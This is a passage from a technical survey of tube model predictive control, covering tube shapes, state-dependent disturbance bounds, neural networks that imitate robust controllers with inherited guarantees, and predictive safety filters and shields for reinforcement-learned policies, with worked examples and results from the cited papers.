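More flexible tubes enlarge the set of states from which the controller can find a plan. *Scalable tube model predictive control of uncertain linear systems using ellipsoidal sets* (2022) notes this advantage of homothetic tubes over rigid ones. *Tube-enhanced Multi-stage MPC for Flexible Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2020) measured the volume of that set for a system with uncertain parameters and disturbances. The volume was 96 with the simplest tube and more than ten times larger with a homothetic tube. A tube with a more general shape gave a still larger volume.

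A comparison in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) shows the price, also for a system with uncertain parameters:

| Controller | Variables | Constraints | Tube size at the end of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | 14 | 84 | – |
| Flexible tube | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Homothetic tube | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |

The homothetic tube is 10% narrower than the flexible one but needs 68 times as many variables. Homothetic tubes need some of the fewest variables when only the tube's shape is counted. The extra variables come from the uncertain parameters, because a formulation that checks every combination of them at every step grows much faster than one that uses precomputed bounds. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* concludes that there is no single best way to implement robust MPC.

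### Optimising the feedback with the plan

All the linear tubes with a fixed $K$ spend the actuator's range in the same way, whatever the plan needs. Optimising $K$ online looks like the obvious remedy, but the error after several steps contains products such as $(A+BK)^3$, so the problem isn't convex. System level synthesis avoids these products by optimising the system's responses to disturbances rather than the feedback matrix:

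$$e_k = \sum_{j<k} \Phi^x_{k,j}\, w_j, \qquad u_k - v_k = \sum_{j<k} \Phi^u_{k,j}\, w_j.$$

The matrix $\Phi^x_{k,j}$ gives the effect of the disturbance at step $j$ on the error at step $k$, and $\Phi^u_{k,j}$ gives the correction that the controller makes for it. The model ties them together through linear equations,

$$\Phi^x_{k+1,j} = A\,\Phi^x_{k,j} + B\,\Phi^u_{k,j}, \qquad \Phi^x_{j+1,j} = I,$$

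so a convex programme can choose the plan and the responses at the same time. Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger (2021), in *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control*, used this to optimise the tube's feedback in every planning problem, which can make the controller much less conservative.

In the linear example $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w$, the controller can cancel each disturbance one step after it occurs, which requires reserving 0.12 of the actuator's range from the second action onwards. Alternatively, the controller can cancel half the resulting error at that step and the rest a step later. The reserve is then 0.06 for the second action and 0.132 after that, and the error can reach 0.16 instead of 0.1. The slower correction is better if the plan needs nearly the whole actuator range at the start, and the faster one is better if the plan brings the state close to a limit. With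 a fixed $K$, the designer must use the same correction for every plan.

The number of responses grows with the square of the horizon, because every step has its own response to every earlier disturbance. With ten state variables and three actuators, a ten-step horizon needs 1,350 numbers for the corrections alone. Sieber and colleagues note that disturbance feedback, a closely related method, is likewise generally less conservative than tubes but takes more computation.

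### Are tubes too conservative?

Engineers often object that a tube makes the system slow and overly conservative, or leaves it with no feasible plan, to guard against a sequence of disturbances that will almost never occur. Surma and Jamshidnejad (2023) write in *State-Dependent Dynamic Tube MPC* that a fixed disturbance bound can make solutions highly conservative. Sun and colleagues note that reserving part of the actuator's range can degrade control.

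Some of this caution is unavoidable. If the exact backward calculation shows that no action is safe from a state, a better tube won't provide one, and the designer must accept a weaker guarantee or a smaller disturbance bound. The cart on the spring also shows that a controller without margins can fail often. The rest of the caution comes from simplifications, and each remedy removes a different one.

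The guarantee holds when the feedback is optimised, because every solution, optimal or not, contains a valid feedback rule and its tube. The controller still needs a suitable terminal set to remain feasible.

A disturbance bound that depends on the state often helps more than a better shape. Model errors usually grow with speed or effort and vanish at rest, but a constant bound has to cover the largest error everywhere. Köhler and colleagues replace $\bar w$ with a function of the plan and the tube size:

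$$s_{k+1} = \rho s_k + \tilde w(z_k, v_k, s_k).$$

Suppose the disturbance in the linear example is at most 10% of the state, so that $\tilde w = 0.1(|z_k| + s_k)$. For a plan that starts at 0.8 and halves the state at each step, the tube's half-width is 0.08 after one step, 0.088 after two and 0.054 after four, and it then shrinks toward zero. With a constant disturbance bound of 0.1, the half-width would be 0.19 after four steps and would not shrink after that.

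The guarantee still holds under two conditions. First, the function must bound the disturbance at every state inside the tube, not only at its centre. Second, the disturbance added by the tube's own size must not make the tube grow without bound. If each unit of tube size adds at most $L_w$ to the disturbance, this requires $\rho + L_w < 1$. In the example, the sum is 0.6.

For the quadrotor, Köhler and colleagues made two parameters uncertain by ±10%. With a constant bound, they would have had to cut either this uncertainty or the permitted angles and inputs by 85%. The state-dependent bound worked without such a cut, although the planned manoeuvres were gentler, with peak angles and inputs 30 to 70% lower than in the test without parameter errors. Computing took about 4.5 times as long as for ordinary MPC, and a cruder formula for the bound cut that time by a third. Their test checked the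 limits only every 0.3 seconds and predicted the tube as if the state stayed constant in between, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the continuous motion.

A state-dependent bound can also change the route. In a simulation in *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022), a rigid tube was too wide for the gap between two obstacles, so the planner went around them. A homothetic tube with a state-dependent bound fit through the gap. Surma and Jamshidnejad found a similar effect with a simulated search-and-rescue robot, which can slow down to narrow its tube before it enters a corridor. Their controller had a solution in more cases than one with a fixed tube, but they learn the disturbance bound, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the learned bound is.

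Tightening the limits online usually adds computation, though careful bounding can avoid much of it. In *Robust Model Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems Based on Concentric Container*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider linear models whose errors are proportional to the state and input. They enclose the predicted states and inputs at each step in a scaled copy of one fixed set. The effect of the model error then scales by the same factor, so they can compute its shape offline. Their controller works from a larger set of states than one with homothetic tubes, and it uses fewer variables and constraints.

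*Tube-enhanced Multi-stage MPC* combines tubes with separate plans for the different ways the uncertainty could turn out. It uses separate plans for only the first step or two, because their number grows quickly, and tubes for the rest of the horizon. With one step of separate plans, the combined controller could start from a larger set of states than the best pure tube controller in the comparison, even when it used the simplest tube. With two steps, the set was even larger, and the combined controller still needed less computation than the pure tube controller.

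Other remedies weaken the guarantee, so that it no longer covers every disturbance within the bound. Margins tuned on simulated runs, as in the solar plant, can be too small for a disturbance that didn't occur in any run. Controllers that plan for a random sample of disturbances, or for a probability distribution, allow constraint violations with some small probability, which may be acceptable when controlling a room's temperature.

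## Neural networks trained to copy a robust controller, from 2018

Many of the narrower tubes require more computing at every step, and a small onboard computer may be too slow. A neural network trained to imitate the controller can return an action in well under a millisecond. Researchers had trained networks to imitate predictive controllers since at least 1998, but a copy is never exact, and the proofs of feasibility and stability covered only the original controller. In 2018 a group in Stuttgart extended these proofs to the copy by treating the copying error as a disturbance.

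### The inheritance argument

Let $\kappa(x)$ be the action that a robust MPC controller computes in state $x$, and $\pi(x)$ the action of a network trained to imitate it. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose an error size $\varepsilon$ and design the MPC so that its guarantees hold even if the applied action is $\kappa(x) + d$, for any $d$ with $|d| \le \varepsilon$.
2. Solve the planning problem for many states and train the network on the results.
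3. Show that $|\pi(x) - \kappa(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every state from which the planning problem has a solution (the feasible set).
4. Conclude that the network's action is always $\kappa(x) + d$ for some allowed $d$. The network therefore inherits recursive feasibility, the limits on state and action, and convergence to a region around the target.

The error bound has to hold at every state the system can visit. If it holds at the current state, the robust design ensures that the next state is also in the feasible set, where the bound holds again, and the same argument applies at each later step. If the error exceeds the bound at even one state along the way, the argument fails, however small the average error is.

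In the linear example $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, a tube controller with $K = -0.7$ that allows for action errors of up to 0.05 has a tube half-width of 0.3 and leaves ±0.24 for the planned action. At $x = 0.95$ it applies −0.45, which brings the next state to at most 0.79. Suppose a network is accurate almost everywhere but applies −0.15 at this state. A disturbance can then push the state to 1.09, beyond its limit of 1. The planning problem has no solution there, so the network has no training examples from that region.

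A policy trained on reward has no $\kappa$ to be compared with, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly.

### A bound tested on random runs

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) applies these steps to a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor's state is a temperature and a concentration, and the controller sets the coolant flow to hold the reactor at an unstable operating point.

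The first difficulty was finding a design that tolerates a realistic error, since small errors can grow enormously over the planning horizon of 180 steps. A design that Pin and colleagues published in 2013 bounded this growth with a Lipschitz constant and did not account for feedback reducing errors. For this reactor, it would have allowed an action error of at most $10^{-41}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 at about the 16th decimal place, so no network could meet that bound.

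Hertneck and colleagues used a growing tube, like the one in Köhler's later framework, based on the known rate at which feedback brings neighbouring trajectories together. For the reactor, that rate is only about 0.4% per step, but it is enough to keep the tube from growing without limit. With an allowed error of 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2, the tube takes up 0.22% of the limits after one step, about 27% after 180, and no more than about 50% even over an infinite horizon.

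They then solved the planning problem at 1.6 million feasible points of a fine grid and trained a small network on the solutions. Its three hidden layers have 2, 50 and 50 neurons.

To check the error bound, they used random trials instead of a proof. Each trial starts in a random feasible state and lets the network control the simulated reactor until it reaches the terminal set, where a simple feedback rule takes over. The trial counts as a success if the network's action stays within 0.0051 of the MPC's action at every state along the way. This tests the network in the states to which its own actions lead. If a share $\tilde\mu$ of $p$ independent trials succeeds, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true success probability $\mu$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

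$$\mu \;\ge\; \tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}.$$

Of 34,980 trials, 99.87% succeeded. At 99% confidence, the margin of error is 0.87 percentage points, so at least 99% of random starts are safe.

The proof doesn't cover the roughly 45 trials that failed, though the reactor may have stayed within its limits in them. Raising the guarantee to 99.9% would take a more accurate network, not more trials, because the share of trials that passed is already below 99.9%. The percentage applies to starts spread evenly over the feasible set. If the failures cluster in one corner, a plant that often starts there is less likely to be covered by the proof. The simulated reactor followed its model exactly, so the network's error was the only disturbance in the trials.

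The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. Solving the planning problem once takes 0.71 seconds, so the training samples alone required more than 300 hours of solver time. The finished network computes an action in 3 milliseconds, over 200 times faster than the optimiser. In 2020 Nubert and colleagues extended the method to a robot arm and used a test that covers the network's error and the model's error together.

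### A bound from covering the state space

Random trials always leave some starts without a guarantee. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, derive the error bound from the spacing of the training points instead. Suppose that the network's error is at most $\varepsilon_D$ at every training point, and let $x^*$ be a training point near the state $x$. The error at $x$ then has three parts:

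$$|\kappa(x) - \pi(x)| \le |\kappa(x) - \kappa(x^*)| + |\kappa(x^*) - \pi(x^*)| + |\pi(x^*) - \pi(x)|.$$

The middle part is at most $\varepsilon_D$. The other two are the changes in the MPC's action and in the network's action between the two points, which the Lipschitz constants $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$ limit. The total is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ if every state has a training point within the covering radius

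$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}}}.$$

The main example is a simulated reactor whose state is four concentrations. The controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5 mol/L. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\varepsilon_D = 0.01$, $L_{\text{MPC}} = 3.15$ and $L_{\text{NN}} = 3.5$, the radius is 0.0060 mol/L. Covering the feasible set took 6,417,883 training points. The MPC needed 20.73 milliseconds per solution in later tests, and at that speed the training points would take about 37 hours of solver time.

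The trained network takes 0.59 milliseconds per action. In 100 simulated runs with a small random disturbance, it broke no limits, and its largest error in 16,000 actions was 0.00086, which is 58 times smaller than the error that the MPC's margins allow for.

How much of this is proved depends on where the constants come from. The value used for the network's Lipschitz constant is a true upper bound, because the constant can't exceed the product of the weight matrices' norms and the activation functions' Lipschitz constants. Whenever a training step pushed this product above 3.5, the software scaled all the matrices down. The designer can't make the network's constant arbitrarily small, because the network must still be roughly as steep as the controller it copies.

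Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the reactor's other constants numerically, including the two Lipschitz constants of its dynamics, which determine the margins, and approximated the feasible set on a grid. For $L_{\text{MPC}}$, they measured the slope of the MPC's action at 10,000 points and took the maximum, 3.15. A maximum over sampled points can miss a steeper spot between them. If the true $L_{\text{MPC}}$ were twice as large, the radius would shrink to 0.0041 and the covering would need almost five times as many points.

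A further condition is that $x$ and its training point $x^*$ lie in the same region in which the MPC's action varies smoothly. The action can jump between regions. For example, a vehicle in front of an obstacle may steer left from one position and right from another a millimetre away. A continuous network has to pass through all the actions in between, so it can't stay within $\varepsilon$ of the MPC on both sides of a jump larger than $2\varepsilon$. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a dense covering doesn't ensure that $x$ and $x^*$ lie in the same region, and that the designer must choose the spacing heuristically.

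### The price of tolerating the error

To design the MPC, Alsmeier and colleagues used a formulation without ancillary feedback. Over $n$ steps of a plan, the margin grows to

$$r_n = \frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\,(L_u\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon_\nu),$$

where $L_x$ and $L_u$ limit how strongly one step magnifies a difference in state and in action, and $\varepsilon_\nu$ bounds any other disturbance. The margin grows geometrically if $L_x$ is above 1.

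A second example is a simulated 1 kg drone that moves only up and down, with 60 m of altitude and a velocity range of 50 m/s. Its thrust ranges from −30 to 30 newtons, with a permitted error of 3 newtons. With $L_x = 1.05$, the margin reaches 9.41 after 29 steps and removes 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. After 46 steps, or 2.3 seconds, no permitted velocity would be left. If feedback instead reduced the error by 10% per step, the margin would never exceed 1.5. Alsmeier and colleagues point out that adding ancillary feedback doesn't automatically achieve this, because one must first prove that the error shrinks.

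In the reactor, $L_x$ is 1.11. Even over a horizon of only ten steps, the margin removes 25% of each concentration's range. The designer can reduce the number of samples by accepting a larger margin. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.09 would double the covering radius and cut the training set from 6.4 million points to about 400,000, but the margin would then remove 39% of the range.

### Covering twelve dimensions

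The number of training points grows as $(R/\delta)^n$, where $R$ is the width of the region and $n$ is the number of state variables. In the reactor, $R$ is 0.4 mol/L, so $R/\delta$ is about 67, which gives 20 million points for the full range. The feasible set is smaller and needed about a third as many.

For a drone model with 12 state variables and the same ratio, the rule gives about $7 \times 10^{21}$ points. Computing the actions at 20.73 milliseconds per point would take a million processors about five million years. With only 6.4 million points, the radius would have to be more than a quarter of each variable's range. The proof would then work only if the two Lipschitz constants added up to less than 0.4, whereas they add up to 6.65 for the reactor.

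Covering only a tube around one planned path still takes a very large number of points. If the tube is a fifth as wide as the full range in every direction, the number of points falls by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, but each cross-section of the tube needs about $3 \times 10^{13}$.

The test of Hertneck and colleagues needs no more trials for 12 state variables than for two, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the number of variables. But the network still has to pass the test, and Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) note in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* that a small, uniform error bound can be hard to achieve for large systems.

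Their alternative is to check the network's output while the system runs. The network outputs a whole sequence of actions, as the MPC would. The controller simulates the sequence with the model and accepts it if it stays within all limits, ends in the terminal set and does at least as well as the fallback plan on the MPC objective. The fallback is the previous plan, shifted by one step and extended with the terminal rule, the same plan used to prove recursive feasibility in tube MPC. The guarantee holds however poor the network is, because a bad network only makes the controller use the fallback more often.

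The check needs one simulation per step and no optimisation. In two simulated benchmarks, it reduced computing time by a factor of ten to ten thousand. Without the check, the networks broke the limits often enough to matter. The scheme needs a safe plan to start from and a model on board, and its basic proof assumes the model predicts the next state exactly.

### Training data from the tube

A tube can also help to train a network without proving anything about it. If an expert controller demonstrates a flight in still air, the demonstration contains only states close to the plan, so when a gust pushes the real drone away from the plan, the network has no examples of the states it reaches. One common remedy is domain randomisation, which applies random disturbances during the demonstrations. Another, DAgger, lets the partly trained network fly and records what the expert would have done in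 the states it reaches. Both usually take many demonstrations.

A robust tube controller already contains the missing information. The tube describes where disturbances can push the drone, and the ancillary feedback gives the right action there. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, therefore pick extra states $x^+$ from the tube at every step of a demonstration and label each of them with

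$$u^+ = v + K(x^+ - z).$$

Each label takes one matrix multiplication instead of a new optimisation. For a drone model with eight state variables, they enclosed the tube's cross-section in a box and used either its $2^8 = 256$ corners or the centres of its 16 faces.

They compared training methods on a simulated seven-second figure of eight. The tube allowed for forces of up to 35% of the drone's weight, and the test applied 25 to 30%. A run succeeded if the drone never broke a limit on its state. The success rates are those after each method had levelled off:

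| Training method | Success in wind | Demonstrations until average success first reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 0% | not reached |
| DAgger | 97.6% | not reached |
| Copying, with extra states from a small part of the tube | 53.5% | not reached |
| Copying, with random disturbances | 98.7% | 15 |
| DAgger, with random disturbances | 99.1% | 20 |
| Copying, with the 16 face centres of the tube | 99.9% | 1 |

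The third method used the same labels but took its states from a region only 5% as large as the tube's cross-section. It performed poorly, which suggests that the extra states help because they reach as far as the wind can push the drone. This fits what Simchowitz and colleagues found about demonstrations with wide coverage.

A network trained on one simulated demonstration flew a real drone in a figure of eight at up to 3.4 m/s in wind from three leaf blowers. In further flights, the drone carried either a drag plate or a 250-gram load on a string, in wind of up to 10 m/s. The network and the tube controller it had copied kept the drone within the position limits, but ordinary MPC exceeded them when the drone carried the load in wind. The tube controller's margins increased its tracking error. On a circle close to the limits, its average horizontal error without added disturbances was 27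 cm, compared with 15 cm for ordinary MPC. The network computed an action in 0.03 milliseconds on the onboard processor, 280 times faster than the tube controller.

Tagliabue and How also taught a network to flip the drone. The expert was the nonlinear method with two predictive controllers. Labelling each extra state with this expert would require a separate optimisation, so they calculated once per time step how the optimal action changes with the state and used this linear approximation to label all the extra states. In simulation, one demonstration was enough for a 100% success rate with and without wind. The best alternative, DAgger with random disturbances, failed in 1% of windy runs after 200 demonstrations.

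The network that flew the real drone was trained in about 100 seconds on two demonstrations. The drone completed all 11 reported flips, five without added disturbances, three with a load on a string and three with a drag plate. With only 11 flips, the failure rate could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. For the flips with added disturbances, Tagliabue and How had to retune the conventional controller that turns the network's commands into motor torques.

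None of these networks has the kind of guarantee that Hertneck and colleagues derived. The tube was estimated from random simulations, and nobody bounded the difference between the network and the expert over the whole tube. Tagliabue and How leave such guarantees to future work with tools that verify a network after training.

The idea also works with more state variables, because it uses only a sample of states from the tube. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation* (Zhao, Tagliabue and How, 2023) applied it to a drone model with 12 state variables, drawing at most 100 random states from the tube per time step. The policy also estimates changes in mass, drag and wind from its recent states and actions. In simulation, training took a fifth of the demonstrations that DAgger needed to stay within all limits. In a wind 36% stronger than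 any in training, the policy's tracking error settled below 10 cm, compared with about 50 cm for an earlier policy without adaptation. The tube had been designed for the weaker wind, so even the expert's guarantee would not have covered this test.

For policies that steer by camera, the tube must also include the error in the estimated position. Tagliabue and How (2022), in *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning*, compute one invariant set for the estimation and control errors together, which is less conservative than using two separate sets. They then pick states from the tube and use a 3D model of the surroundings to generate the camera image at each one. After one demonstration, the network followed the trajectory in more than 90% of simulated runs with sensor noise and disturbances. The method assumes that the network reacts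 to image noise about as strongly as the expert's state estimator does. If it reacts more strongly, the drone can leave the tube even when every disturbance stays within its bound.

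## Reinforcement-learned policies inside a tube controller, from 2018

A network trained on reward didn't copy a controller, so it has no reference policy against which to measure its action error. The policy with the highest possible reward doesn't work as a reference, because nobody knows that policy and a high reward doesn't imply stability. The designer therefore has to add something that defines which actions are acceptable. Since 2018 researchers have done this by filtering the policy's actions, putting a tracking controller beneath the policy, using a predictive controller as the policy, or writing a stability condition into the reward.

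### The policy proposes and a filter checks

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a predictive safety filter that works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It repeats the following procedure at every time step:

1. The policy proposes an action $u_L$ for the measured state $x$.
2. The filter searches for a plan that starts at $x$, respects tightened limits and ends in a terminal safe set, from which a simple known controller can keep the system within its limits for good. Among all such plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal:

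$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u_L - v_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_0 = x,\;\; z_{i+1} = f(z_i,v_i),\;\; z_i \in \bar{\mathbb{X}}_i,\;\; v_i \in \bar{\mathbb{U}}_i,\;\; z_N \in \bar{\mathbb{X}}_T.$$

3. The system applies $v_0$. If the proposal was safe, $v_0 = u_L$ and the filter has changed nothing.
4. If no such plan exists, the filter looks for a plan that is one step shorter. The rest of the previous plan, corrected by feedback for the latest disturbance, always solves this shorter problem. If the filter has to keep shortening the plan, the state eventually reaches the terminal set and the simple controller takes over.

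This is tube MPC with the cost replaced by the distance to the proposal. The terminal set also meets a weaker condition than in tube MPC, because the simple controller must keep the state within the limits but not necessarily within the terminal set. The old plan therefore can't always be extended by a step, and the plan may have to get shorter.

The earlier linear example was $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, $|x| \le 1$ and $|u| \le 0.5$. The filter uses three-step plans, a tube that grows from zero under the feedback $K = -0.7$, and a terminal set in which $u = -0.7x$ respects the limits. For these numbers, the search reduces to one condition on the first action, $|1.2x + u| \le 0.9$. At $x = 0.8$, the filter accepts every action from −0.5 to −0.06. A proposal of −0.2 passes unchanged. A proposal of +0.3 would take the state to 1.26 even without a disturbance, so the filter replaces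 it with −0.06.

The missing reference is a range of actions rather than a single one. The filter accepts every action in the range as correct and corrects any action outside it. The proof doesn't depend on where $u_L$ comes from, so it holds whether the network is untrained, changes after every update, or contains a programming error. This makes filters attractive during training, when a policy has to try actions whose effects it hasn't learned yet.

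The trade-off is that the filter does not guarantee convergence. Tube MPC converges because the optimal cost falls at every step, and the filter has no such cost. If a policy in the example always pushes outwards with full force, the filter holds the state between 0.8 and 1 indefinitely. The filter therefore bounds the drift only by the width of the permitted region.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without ever passing 185°. The filter used a model learned from data, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability. The margin grew from 2% of each limit after one step to about 38% after the full 20 steps. After eight training episodes of 70 steps each, the pendulum reached the top without breaking a limit, while the policy without the filter broke them. The filter also intervened less often as the model improved. They proved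 that for every margin there is a model error small enough for the margin to cover, but they gave no value for that error. They chose the numbers for the pendulum by simulation, so the proof doesn't fully cover this test.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small deviations from the assumed model can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened limits. This problem always has a solution, which steers the state back to the region where the original filter works.

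### Shields and learned models

A shield either applies the policy's action unchanged or hands control to a backup controller. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) uses a nonlinear predictive controller as the backup, which brings the system to a resting point along a planned path. Before each action, the shield checks whether the backup could still do this from the state the action would lead to. The check requires a tube around the backup's path. Li and Bastani estimate this tube by simulating many runs and drawing a box around the simulated states at each time step.

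They tested the shield on a cart with a pole and on two simulated particles that move among random obstacles, with 150 runs per task. The policy alone was often unsafe, but no run with the robust shield was. A shield that ignored disturbances was only slightly safer than the policy alone. In the hardest task, a particle that steers like a car, the robust shield lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%. This loss depends on the quality of the backup controller. A linear one was just as safe but could recover the system from fewer states, so it had to take over more often.

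The proof is much weaker than these results. For four state variables and the 1,500 samples Li and Bastani used, their formula only ensures, with 99% confidence, that the state leaves a given box with a probability of at most 16%. These bounds add up over the plan, so with seven or more boxes the total exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 1% per box would take about 600,000 samples. Li and Bastani also reused boxes computed for one starting state and estimated the terminal set by simulation, and they acknowledge that these shortcuts invalidate the proof. The 150 safe runs per task are still evidence of safety, but at the 95% confidence level they are compatible with a failure rate of 2%.

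*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) replaces the known equations with five small neural networks trained on data. Each network predicts its own tube of ellipsoids, and the filter accepts an action only if all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. A weak but safe controller collects the first data over 8,000 steps, which take less than three minutes at 50 steps a second. The terminal set initially covers the region of the starting states and grows during training, because otherwise the policy could never explore further than one plan's length from that region.

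The four simulated tasks were a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-joint robot arm and a drone with 12 state variables. The filter led to significantly fewer violations than other safe-learning methods, but its final reward was slightly lower than the best competitor's. Gronauer and colleagues then added a physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20%. This reduced violations by a further factor of about ten, to zero for the pendulum and nearly zero for the drone, without lowering the reward.

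The safety argument allows no violations, so any violation shows that an assumption failed. The argument requires the five tubes to capture the real trajectory, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption. It also requires feedback that makes errors shrink, but they set every entry of the feedback matrix $K$ to 0.5 by hand in all four tasks. In the worst run with the robot arm, the filter found no plan in about 39% of the time steps. After several failures in a row, the software turned the limits into penalties, which suspends the guarantee. With five networks and five-step plans, the filter also took at least 0.41 seconds to make one decision for the pendulum, about 20 times as long as a control step at 50 hertz.

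Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) say in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* that earlier neural-network filters often fail because they let plans pass through regions where the model has little data. Their filter only allows plans through regions where the networks agree. They prove that its tube contains the real states if the networks' average prediction is correct in those regions and the networks don't underestimate the noise. They tested a simplified version, which was substantially safer during training than the earlier filters and earned as much reward as learning without a filter.

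All these filters need a model, either derived from physics or learned by a network. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the explicit model by learning the filter's parameters through reinforcement learning. It provides a certificate of lasting safety, but the certificate doesn't yet cover uncertainty about the system.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a system safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car that could park in any of four places. The learned policy suggested one manoeuvre for each place and gave each a weight. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the manoeuvres that had the highest weights at the start. They tested an ordinary filter that planned two seconds ahead and stayed as close as possible to the top-weighted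 manoeuvre. It parked the car in all 50 scenarios without the wall, but in the other 50 it stopped the car in front of the wall and never parked it.

Jun and Joa instead describe the four manoeuvres as one probability distribution $P$ over trajectories and choose the most likely permitted trajectory by minimising $-\log P$. If the wall rules out one manoeuvre, the planner chooses the most likely trajectory that remains. The car reached a parking place in 98 scenarios with one-second plans and in 99 with two-second plans, without a collision. Their planning problem contains no margins for disturbances and no terminal set, so the tube proof does not apply and the absence of collisions is only a test result. The simulated car can also stop within one time step, which makes a safe fallback easy to find.

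They also derive a limit on the reward that filtering can cost. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total reward with discount factor $\gamma$, $\eta$ the largest amount by which a single action can be better or worse than the policy's average, and $\kappa$ the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the filtered and unfiltered choice of action. Then

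$$J_{\text{filtered}} \ge J - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\kappa}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the formula bounds the loss at 1,400. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative. Also, $\kappa$ is infinite if the policy samples from a continuous range of actions and the filter returns one definite action. For now, tests estimate the loss better than this formula.

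### The policy plans and a controller follows

In this arrangement, the network chooses a target, such as a tilt angle, and a conventional controller tracks it. The drone in *GustPilot* flew this way. The target is the inner loop's reference and the tracking error is the drift, so the network's action error no longer matters for that loop.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, analyse what happens when a policy learns on a simplified model in which every target takes effect immediately, and then has to work on the full system. They make two main assumptions about tracking. Let $r_t$ be the target and $e_t$ the expected tracking error. The controller must reduce old errors by a factor $\alpha < 1$ per step, and each change of the target may add at most $\beta$ times its size:

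$$e_t \le \alpha\, e_{t-1} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\,\|r_t - r_{t-1}\|.$$

The expected changes of the target over the whole run must also add up to at most a constant $R$. If the policy stays safe on the simplified model with probability at least $1-p$, the full system stays safe for the run with probability at least

$$1 - p - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta R),$$

where $L$ limits how strongly a tracking error changes the probabilities of the next state. The factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ is the one from the scalar error recursion, with changes of the target in the role of the disturbance.

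Suppose the controller closes 20% of the gap to the new target at each step, so that $\alpha = \beta = 0.8$, and the target tilt changes by at most 0.05 radians per step. If the tracking error starts at zero, it never exceeds 0.2 radians, which gives a tube of constant width. The bound on the safety probability, however, keeps falling as the target changes. Over 100 steps, the changes can add up to $R = 5$ radians, which lowers the bound by $20L$. To keep this loss below 5%, $L$ must be at most 0.0025 per radian. But a tilt error of one radian changes a drone's speed by about half a metre per second in a 0.05-second step, so $L$ could be that small only if the random disturbances were enormous. Rabiei and colleagues simulated a quadrotor whose equations contain no noise, so no finite $L$ exists for it.

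Their tests nevertheless support the idea that safety depends on tracking. A policy trained on position and velocity alone had to fly a quadrotor to a point on the edge of the permitted area. They combined it with tracking controllers of different stiffness and damping and flew from 100 starting states with each. The quadrotor left the area only with controllers that were both slow (a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of at most 0.6).

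This guarantee doesn't hold for every policy. A policy that jitters makes $R$ large, and Rabiei and colleagues leave methods that enforce a limit on $R$ to future work. The policy must also be safe on the simplified model. FaSTrack avoids that requirement by checking the planned path against enlarged obstacles. A designer could do the same for a learned planner by limiting how fast its target may move and filtering the targets with the tracking error as the margin.

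### Reward tunes a predictive controller

MPC can also serve as the policy itself, in place of a network. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (Brandner, Gros and Lucia, 2025) trains the parameters of the planning problem as other algorithms train a network's weights. The algorithm estimates from the rewards how each parameter affects the total reward and adjusts it accordingly. MPC behaves sensibly before any training because it starts from a model. Because it has few parameters, it can be trained with faster update rules that would need too much memory for a large network. On a chemical reactor, this method needed less data than standard deep reinforcement learning.

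Whether a tube guarantee still holds under tuning depends on which parameters change. The proof of recursive feasibility uses the tube, the tightened limits and the terminal set, but not the cost, so reinforcement learning can change the cost weights at any time and the system will still respect its limits. Convergence to the target also requires the terminal cost to satisfy its inequality with the new weights. The weights must stop changing too, because the convergence proof compares the optimal cost at consecutive states.

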